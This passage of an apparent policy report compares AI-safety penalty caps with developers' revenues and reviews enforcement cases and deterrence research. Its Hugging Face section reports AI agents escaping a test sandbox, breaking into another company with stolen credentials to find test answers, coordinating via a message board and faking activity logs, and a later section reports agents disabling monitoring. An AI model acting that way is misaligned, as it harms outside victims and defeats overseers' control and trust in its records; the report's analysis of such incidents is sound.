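These comparisons depend on which revenue figure is used. Booked revenue is what a company earned in a financial year, according to its accounts. A run rate scales recent revenue, often a single month's, up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue in any year so far. The laws use booked revenue. Run rates are unaudited, but they better show how large a fixed cap is relative to a company's current revenue.

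OpenAI is private and doesn't publish its accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, citing audited documents that Zitron says the Financial Times independently verified. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, which cites the company's filing for its November 2026 stock-market listing. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion, and Alphabet reported $402.8 billion. xAI, which develops Grok, merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX at the start of 2026. SpaceX's 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

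Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Financial Times reporting described in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Earlier press reports had said $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had started from $40 billion in August and added 70% growth. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships, to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. The two run rates are therefore only roughly comparable.

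| Company and period | Revenue | SB 53, and RAISE Act first violation: $1 million | RAISE Act later violation: $3 million | SB 1047 example: $69 million, then $208 million | Article 101: 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | 0.0077% | 0.023% | 0.53%, then 1.6% | $392 million |
| OpenAI, run rate, September 2026 (unaudited) | $50 billion | 0.0020% | 0.0060% | 0.14%, then 0.42% | $1.5 billion |
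| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.585 billion | 0.022% | 0.065% | 1.5%, then 4.5% | $138 million |
| Anthropic, run rate, October 2026 (unaudited) | $81 billion | 0.0012% | 0.0037% | 0.09%, then 0.26% | $2.4 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $402.8 billion | 0.00025% | 0.00074% | 0.017%, then 0.052% | $12.1 billion |
| Meta, 2025 | $201.0 billion | 0.00050% | 0.0015% | 0.035%, then 0.10% | $6.0 billion |
| SpaceX, 2025 | $18.7 billion | 0.0053% | 0.016% | 0.37%, then 1.1% | $561 million |

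Each percentage is the penalty divided by the revenue. For OpenAI in 2025, for example, $1 million divided by $13,070 million is 0.0077%. The EU ceilings are 3% of revenues already given in dollars, so only the €15 million minimum needs converting. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI achieved record revenue thanks to tripled computing capacity, says CFO* (2026) gives $20 billion as around €17 billion, which makes a euro worth about $1.18. At that rate the minimum is $17.7 million, which is 3% of $590 million. Every company in the table has revenue above $590 million, so 3% of its revenue exceeds the minimum.

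The SB 1047 column assumes that every company's training run cost $694 million, the figure from the earlier calculation, although their actual costs would differ. For OpenAI, SB 1047's cap for a first violation would have been 69 times SB 53's cap and less than a fifth of the EU ceiling. For Anthropic, the cap for a later violation would have been higher than the EU ceiling based on its 2025 revenue. Relative to revenue, a cap based on compute is largest for a young company that trains large models and has few customers, and very small for Alphabet. SB 1047 would have required harm or an imminent threat before a court could impose any of its penalties shown here.

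### OpenAI's revenue by the minute

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025 (The Star, *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*, 2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, about every 26 minutes. Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, or 600 times that maximum.

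Measured against OpenAI's booked revenue for 2025, the maximum state penalty of $1 million equals 40 minutes of revenue, and the EU ceiling falls to $392 million, or 392 times that penalty. The run rate is higher than booked revenue because revenue grew during the year. Jacobs writes in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that monthly revenue averaged $1.1 billion over the year but was approaching $2 billion by the end. Applying Article 101's 3% to the run rate therefore overstates the ceiling by about half.

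OpenAI's revenue in its latest reported quarter, July to September 2026, was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million, the maximum SB 53 penalty, every 13 minutes. At the $50 billion annual run rate, it takes in $1 million in ten and a half minutes and $3 million, New York's maximum for a later violation, in about half an hour. Three percent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 maximum SB 53 penalties, but this would be the EU ceiling only after OpenAI had earned $50 billion in a financial year. At the mistaken $70 billion figure, taking in $1 million would require seven and a half minutes, so the $20 billion error makes little difference to the comparison with the state caps.

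The choice of year can change the EU ceiling far more. If the Commission uses revenue from the year before its decision, it could fine Anthropic at most $138 million in December 2026. A decision in 2027 would use 2026 revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the ceiling about $1.5 billion, eleven times as high.

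### At the $500 million threshold

The state caps are highest relative to revenue for a company whose annual revenue has just passed $500 million. For that company, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, or 17.5 hours' worth, and a $3 million penalty is 0.6%. The EU cap is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, the cap is €15 million, which is $17.7 million at $1.18 to the euro, or about 3.5% of revenue.

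As a share of revenue, SB 53's cap is therefore about 800 times larger for the smallest company it applies to than for Alphabet. A cap of 0.2% of revenue would be $26 million for OpenAI and $806 million for Alphabet.

Few successful developers are likely to stay near the threshold for long. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and twelve times that in 2025. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have owed no civil penalty for its conduct that year, because its 2024 revenue was below the threshold. When the penalty first applied to it, in January 2026, the $1 million maximum was 0.022% of its annual revenue, compared with 0.2% for a developer at the threshold.

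### How growth shrinks a fixed cap

OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. A penalty of $1 million would have equalled nearly four and a half hours of OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 88 minutes in 2024. By September 2026 it equalled ten and a half minutes, a twenty-fifth of the time in 2023.

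Inflation of 3% a year would take about 23 years to halve the real value of a fixed cap, but OpenAI's growth halved the cap's share of its revenue in about eight months, between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Its annualised revenue passed $40 billion that August, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*.

Revenue growth has also reduced the RAISE Act's maximum penalty, relative to OpenAI's revenue, almost as much as Governor Hochul's tenfold cut did. The $10 million cap that New York's legislature passed would have been 0.17% of OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2024 and 0.02% by September 2026. Restoring that cap would therefore bring the maximum penalty back to only about an eighth of that 2024 percentage.

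A fixed cap deters a breach less as revenue grows if the gain from the breach grows too. Skipping a $2 million assessment saves a developer $2 million even after its revenue doubles, so the cap deters this as much as before. But the gain from releasing a model sooner rises with revenue. Suppose a new model adds 1% to OpenAI's revenue, and sales lost to a delay are never recovered. At the 2023 run rate, an 18-day delay would have lost the company $1 million in sales. At the September 2026 run rate, it would lose that much in less than 18 hours. If a required test takes a week, skipping it at the 2026 rate would bring in about $10 million in extra sales, ten times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The profit would be smaller, because OpenAI has to pay for the computing that serves those customers.

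### Companies that lose money

A company with high revenue may still have no money left over to pay a fine. In 2025, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Anthropic's operating loss that year was $8.1 billion, more than its revenue, but the loss fell to $693 million in the first half of 2026. The companies' net losses are much larger but are a poor measure of whether they could pay. Of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable.

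A fine of 3% of revenue affects profitable and loss-making developers differently. Alphabet's maximum EU fine of $12.1 billion would be about 9% of its 2025 net income, which the trade publication Verdict gives as $132.2 billion. Meta's would be 7% of its operating income. OpenAI would have to pay its maximum fine of $392 million from investors' money, which would increase its $20.9 billion operating loss by about 2%. This could hurt OpenAI more than a profitable company, because it would then have to raise the money again, or less, because investors who accept a loss that large may not worry about another $392 million. Under the theory of expected penalties, there is no reason to treat a loss-making company differently as long as it can pay.

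OpenAI and Anthropic can both afford the maximum penalties, at least for now. OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash, and raised $122 billion in March 2026. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, 29 times its 2025 revenue. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this is most of the $141 billion it had raised. In November it raised another $107.3 billion through its listing and a private sale of shares. The $138 million ceiling is about 0.1% of what Anthropic held in June, and $1 million is less than 0.001%. Shavell's judgment-proof problem does not arise with penalties of this size, although it still could if the companies had to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

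Large spending commitments and plans limit how much of their cash developers could use to pay fines. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion is due within twelve months. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. If investors stopped funding plans on this scale, a fine of several hundred million dollars could matter a good deal, but a fine of $1 million still wouldn't.

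Compute spending may be a better yardstick than revenue for a company that invests far ahead of its sales. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). It spent 60% more than its revenue, at a rate of $1 million every 72 minutes. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models. That is $1 million every 50 minutes. By this measure, too, the state caps equal about an hour of a developer's spending.

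The totals are much higher for penalties based on compute. If all of OpenAI's $10.59 billion had counted under the RAISE Act's first draft, the draft's 5% and 15% caps would have been $530 million and $1.6 billion, both above the EU's $392 million. These estimates are rough because the payments probably also covered experiments and smaller models, and because the cost of frontier models trained in earlier years would have to be added.

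Anthropic's 2025 operating loss included $1.5 billion for the settlement of *Bartz*, a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. That is about a third of the company's revenue that year and 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A company that ranks its legal risks by cost would put private copyright claims far above California's AI safety law.

Revenue may also understate what a developer gains by moving fast. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including stock options, or more than 18 times its run rate. If investors valued additional revenue at the same multiple, a breach that added $1 million to annual sales would add more than $18 million to the company's value. They might value it differently, because the multiple is an average across all of the company's revenue. But managers who own shares could reasonably care more about the share price than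 about this year's sales.

### Revenue from other products

Most of Alphabet's and Meta's revenue comes from businesses that long predate their current AI models. Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, brought in $95.9 billion, or 84%, of Alphabet's $113.8 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet Q4 Revenue Jumps 18% YoY*. Campaign Asia's *Meta hits $200 billion revenue milestone on AI-powered ad surge* reports that advertising made up nearly 97% of Meta's revenue in the same quarter.

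SpaceX mainly sells satellite internet and rocket launches. Its AI segment, which includes the social network X, brought in 17% of 2025 revenue, or about $3.2 billion. Jacobs reports in *SpaceX files for record-breaking IPO with rockets, AI, and Mars ambitions* that the segment lost $6.36 billion. If the EU courts decided that only the AI segment's turnover counted under Article 101, SpaceX's maximum fine would fall from $561 million to about $95 million.

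These cases support Polinsky and Shavell's objection that a company's size is a poor basis for setting fines. Suppose Alphabet and OpenAI each skipped the same test on equally capable models and made the same additional sales. Alphabet's maximum EU fine would be 31 times OpenAI's, although its gain and the expected harm would be no larger. Under SB 53, their maximum penalties would be the same.

The objection is weaker if AI helps to sell the older products. A Campaign Asia headline credits AI for Meta's growth in advertising, and Alphabet attributed growth in its cloud business, which has a run rate of over $70 billion, to demand for AI products. Releasing a better model a month early might then bring in more from advertising or cloud computing than from subscriptions to the model. That extra revenue would be difficult to estimate, and the company would have a strong incentive to understate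 it. Using group revenue avoids a dispute over the estimate but includes a lot of revenue that has nothing to do with AI.

Setting a maximum penalty too high also does less damage than setting it too low. The Commission can fine Alphabet far less than $12.1 billion if the breach was minor, but a California court that thinks a violation deserves $50 million cannot order more than $1 million for it. The drawback of a very high maximum is that a company can infer little from it about what it would actually pay.

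### A cap per violation and a total ceiling

SB 53 limits the penalty for each violation, whereas Article 101 seems to limit the total fine in a single decision. Although 392 maximum SB 53 penalties fit under OpenAI's EU ceiling, 393 violations, each penalized at the maximum, could leave OpenAI owing more in California than that ceiling. In New York, it would take only 132 violations, assuming that every violation after the first is penalized as a later one.

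How close the penalty in a real case could come to the EU ceiling depends on how the court counts violations. In the earlier example of two models launched together, the most likely maximum of $4 million or $5 million is about 1% of OpenAI's EU ceiling for 2025. The highest count gives a maximum of $360 million, which is nearly as much as OpenAI's ceiling but only 3% of Alphabet's.

Penalties from different authorities can also add up. A developer that fails to publish a transparency report in 2027 could owe a total of $3 million across the three states if it is a first violation in each. That equals about two hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The Commission could fine the same company for a related breach of EU law.

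The EU maximum is also further from what a company is likely to pay than the state maximums are. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, a larger share than in most of its recent platform cases, OpenAI would owe $39 million based on its 2025 revenue, or 39 times California's maximum penalty.

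## What has happened when frontier developers were accused of violations?

By early December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no case seeking a penalty under SB 53. He had sued OpenAI in November over an attack by its AI agents, but he used an older consumer protection law with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. Nine months earlier, a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking SB 53.

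### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, in case they deceive their developers, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

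OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

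A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before it could decide whether OpenAI had broken the promise. If OpenAI honestly misread its own framework, SB 53's good-faith exception might cover its statements but not the breach, though a court would probably treat the breach as less severe. The clarification could also cause trouble if it changed the framework instead of explaining it, because OpenAI would then have had 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

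Nolan writes that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on the severity and duration of the breach. The act mentions severity but not duration. If the court counted the missing safeguards as one violation and a false claim of compliance as another, the maximum penalty would be $2 million. It would be much higher only if the court counted each safeguard or each day separately.

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the act again, with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. If each of the three models involved one broken commitment and one false statement, the maximum penalty would total $6 million, or about an hour of OpenAI's revenue at its September run rate.

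The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the lack of a lawsuit doesn't show that the office looked at the February complaint and rejected it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to gain wider permissions, and moved through OpenAI's research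 network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its servers, partly with stolen credentials.

According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found a message board where they could coordinate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

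The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, took the view that OpenAI did not have to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, an official there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident clearly did not apply, because nobody had died or suffered bodily injury and the harm was far short of a catastrophe.

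The part of the definition about deception is harder to dismiss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED takes the exclusion to cover the test that OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive their own developer, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The state could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, but it would still have had to show the increase in catastrophic risk. Snow's view does not bind a court, but it would make a penalty for failing to report hard to win.

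SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised particular controls in its framework and ran the test without them, it could owe a penalty for breaking the framework, whether or not the attack was reportable.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Unlike SB 53's, its penalty clause applied to violations that caused harm to property or theft of property, and the state could have argued that the break-in counted as either. The state would also have had to prove that OpenAI broke one of the bill's duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care. The cap for a first violation was $69 million in the earlier example of a $694 million training run.

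Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state had little independent information. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research had investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The audits that SB 1047 would have required might have supplied some of this evidence.

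### California goes to court

Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants whom the state may identify later. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes and broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its experiments.

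The complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred the difference when he called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". The better documented cases include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator access to critical systems.

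Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

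Pusateri also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. These incidents may make Bonta's choice of defendant look unfair, but they are a weak defence to the claims themselves. If several laboratories knew that agents could escape, a court may find it easier to conclude that OpenAI should have expected an escape.

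In its defence, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. California's complaint questions whether the problem is under control. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

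The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones. It also asks the court to treat OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants an injunction, disgorgement of profits, the return of any money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and civil penalties. NPR reported that the state seeks damages, but the complaint's title does not list them.

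### Why sue under a law with a $2,500 penalty?

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. News reports of the case mention no separate claim for SB 53 penalties and give no reason from Bonta for omitting one. The two laws differ in ways that could explain his choice.

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework, whereas the UCL covers misleading statements about any part of a business. A claim that OpenAI kept its tests isolated could fall outside SB 53 if the danger was a hacked database rather than a mass-casualty event. Under the UCL, the state has to show only that the statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive. The state can also sue under the UCL over conduct up to four years old, while SB 53 has applied only since January 2026.

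The UCL also provides for injunctions, which SB 53's penalty section does not. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the state wants the court to require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million.

Disgorgement could also cost more, though it is hard to calculate here. OpenAI made an operating loss in 2025 and earned nothing directly from breaking into Hugging Face. The state could argue that weak controls saved the company money or let it release models sooner, but it would then need to separate the resulting profits from OpenAI's other earnings.

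The nuisance claim could also be expensive, because a court can order a defendant to pay for removing the danger. In 2019, three companies that had made or sold lead paint agreed to pay $305 million to settle a public nuisance case in California. The analogy to AI testing is loose, because lead paint was still in people's homes, whereas the Hugging Face attack was over and had one main victim. The state answers that agents could escape again and that anyone with a computer on the internet could be the next victim. One of the main disputes in the case will probably be whether such a risk is a public nuisance.

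Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side must hand over evidence. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. The evidence may matter more than the penalty to a state that learned of the attack from the companies involved.

The attorney general could still seek SB 53 penalties later if evidence from the lawsuit showed that OpenAI had broken its published framework, because UCL remedies normally add to those under other laws. A breach of SB 53 could also support a UCL claim, since the UCL bans "unlawful" practices, which lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

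### How $2,500 becomes hundreds of millions

At $2,500 each, 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. That is a small number for a consumer case, because courts have often counted each person a company misled, or each message it sent them, as a violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the misleading sales pitch, rather than one for each false claim in it.

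California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, shows how large the total can be. The state accused the company of hiding serious complications from doctors and patients. In 2020 a San Diego judge found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the state's False Advertising Law. The violations included misleading brochures and the instructions that came with the implants. The judge ordered the company to pay $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million.

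In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal reduced the total penalty to $302 million. It struck out the penalties for sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the representatives had said in each one. That left 241,630 violations at $1,250 each. The $302 million is 302 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation and about 2.3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

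Judges do not always count violations in the way that gives the highest penalty. Millions of people may have seen misleading prices on the shopping website Overstock, but the trial judge calculated the penalty by the number of days rather than the number of people. The Court of Appeal upheld the penalty of about $6.8 million in *People v. Overstock.com* (2017).

The state has asked for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. The total would double if both named OpenAI entities were liable for every violation. The table shows the maximum penalty under several possible ways of counting violations. Its figure of one million readers is an assumption.

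| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum, one defendant | Maximum, both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action in that attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading safety claim | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

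Counting losses of control is the simplest method and gives a maximum penalty below SB 53's for a single violation. A court might prefer to count each outside organisation whose systems the agents entered, which could give an even smaller number. Counting agents or actions seems harder to justify. The state is complaining about the business practice of running dangerous tests without enough protection, and OpenAI did not decide separately on each of the 17,000 actions. Counting agents would also make the penalty for an attack by one fast agent much lower than for the same attack by 700 slow ones.

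The misleading statements could lead to a far larger total, since they fit the method used in the encyclopedia and pelvic mesh cases. But the state would need evidence of who saw them, and most ChatGPT users have probably never read a report on how OpenAI isolates its experiments. If the state could prove 20,000 readers and the judge ordered $1,250 for each, the total would be $25 million for one defendant. If the judge counted by the day instead, as in the Overstock case, the penalty for a statement that stayed online for a year would be at most $912,500.

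The judge would also have to set a penalty below the maximum if the maximum was too harsh. The UCL lists factors to consider, including the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth. Polinsky and Shavell would object to including net worth.

The state and federal constitutions forbid excessive fines too. In a 2005 case about free cigarettes, the California Supreme Court told judges to compare a fine with the defendant's culpability and ability to pay, the harm, and the penalties in similar statutes. The last comparison could help OpenAI, which could argue that in 2025 legislators considered false statements by AI developers and thought $1 million was enough for one such statement. The state would reply that legislators left the UCL in force, and that a false safety claim that reaches a million people is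 worse than one that reaches ten.

A developer therefore cannot work out its likely penalty in advance. SB 53 at least sets a maximum for one violation, but under the UCL the total could be less than OpenAI spends on a few hours of computing, or more than $392 million, the maximum EU fine based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

### Other states, and the chance of federal preemption

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, more than five months before California did. The state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit brings ten claims against Altman and five OpenAI entities, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Florida seeks up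 to $10,000 per violation, plus damages, disgorgement and an injunction.

One hundred violations at Florida's rate would match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. A product with many users also creates more possible violations to count than a laboratory test does. If Florida proved that ChatGPT had misled 30,000 residents and a judge counted each as a violation at the full rate, the penalty would be $300 million. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which California's penalties for developers do not provide for. Personal liability might worry a chief executive more than a penalty that the company could cover by raising money from investors.

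At least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by November, according to the Associated Press. These cases concern harm to users from, for example, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, and do not depend on how much computing a model used or whether its developer published a framework. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, according to Myrow, so more suits over testing may follow. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show the testing is safe. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, has opened an inquiry into the whole industry.

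Congress could override some of these penalties, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order did not override any of them, because that takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. The safety agreement that AI companies later signed at the White House does not override state law either, because it is not binding.

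Some supporters of regulation also want federal rules. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local after the attack that he did not regret doing so and that AI was better regulated at the federal level. He wants a federal institute to oversee the kind of training he blames for the incident.

The effect of any federal statute would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode state laws written specifically for frontier AI, the penalties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's act would no longer apply. Congress often preserves general consumer protection laws when it overrides state rules on a particular subject. If it did so here, California could still seek $2,500 per violation for misleading the public. OpenAI would have a better argument against the injunction, because a court order specifying how a company must isolate and monitor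 its models looks much like state regulation of AI, whichever statute the judge relies on.

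## Do fines change how companies behave?

By early December 2026, no frontier developer had paid a penalty under the state AI laws or Article 101, so nobody can compare a developer's conduct before and after one. The evidence has to come from other fields, mainly pollution, accounting and privacy. Fines in those fields have sometimes worked much better than their size would suggest, especially where regulators could easily see a breach.

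### Small fines at paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States between 1988 and 1996. Each mill had to measure two common water pollutants and report the results every month. The mills reported 423 violations of their pollution limits. Regulators imposed 24 fines, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000.

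In the year after a fine, the violation rate across the whole state was about two-thirds lower than it would otherwise have been. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. In the second year, the reduction shrank to a little over a quarter. The statistical model adjusts for differences between mills and for regulators inspecting the worst ones more often. A simple comparison of years after a fine with other years gives a similar first-year reduction, 62%.

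Shimshack and Ward think mill managers don't know how strict their regulator is and learn by watching how it treats other mills. On this account, a fine on one mill raised the probability that every mill in the state used to calculate its own expected penalty. The past record alone would not have frightened managers, because regulators imposed only about one fine for every 18 violations, making the expected penalty roughly $2,700 per violation. Either compliance was cheap, or managers also feared that a fine might bring bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator.

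Being fined at all seems to have mattered more than the size of the fine. A fine 1% larger led to about 0.11% fewer violations. If that estimate holds for larger fines, one ten times as large would reduce violations by about a further 22%. This suggests that California may have weakened deterrence less by lowering its highest cap than it would by never bringing a case. But 24 fines are too few to separate the effect of size from that of being fined at all, and none of them came near $1 million.

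Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and one extra inspection had only a small effect. The mills reported their own violations, so a fine could have led them to falsify reports instead of complying. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by comparing reports from months with and without an inspector present, and found no sign of false reporting. Employees who falsified a report also risked prison.

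The learning effect is probably even stronger among AI developers, because there are only a few large ones, they watch each other closely, and a penalty against one would be front-page news. But monitoring is much weaker. A mill's limit is a number and a breach shows up in its monthly report, whereas people can argue for months about whether a developer's safety test was adequate.

Large companies appear to respond to enforcement. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that paper mills with larger owners responded less to inspections than other mills did, but more to other enforcement actions. However, even the largest paper company was far smaller than Alphabet.

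Research on corporate crime as a whole is less encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Neither laws nor punitive sanctions significantly deterred companies when used alone. Regulatory policy did, though not in every type of study. The studies differed considerably in what they counted as corporate crime, and an evidence map by 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public programmes, rates confidence in the review as "low".

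The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The mills already had monthly reports and about one inspection a year, so regulators were adding fines to existing supervision. Schell-Busey and colleagues also point to "responsive regulation", in which a regulator starts with advice and moves to heavier sanctions if a company doesn't respond. SB 53 has a penalty but no routine inspections. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, will be closer to the supervision the mills had.

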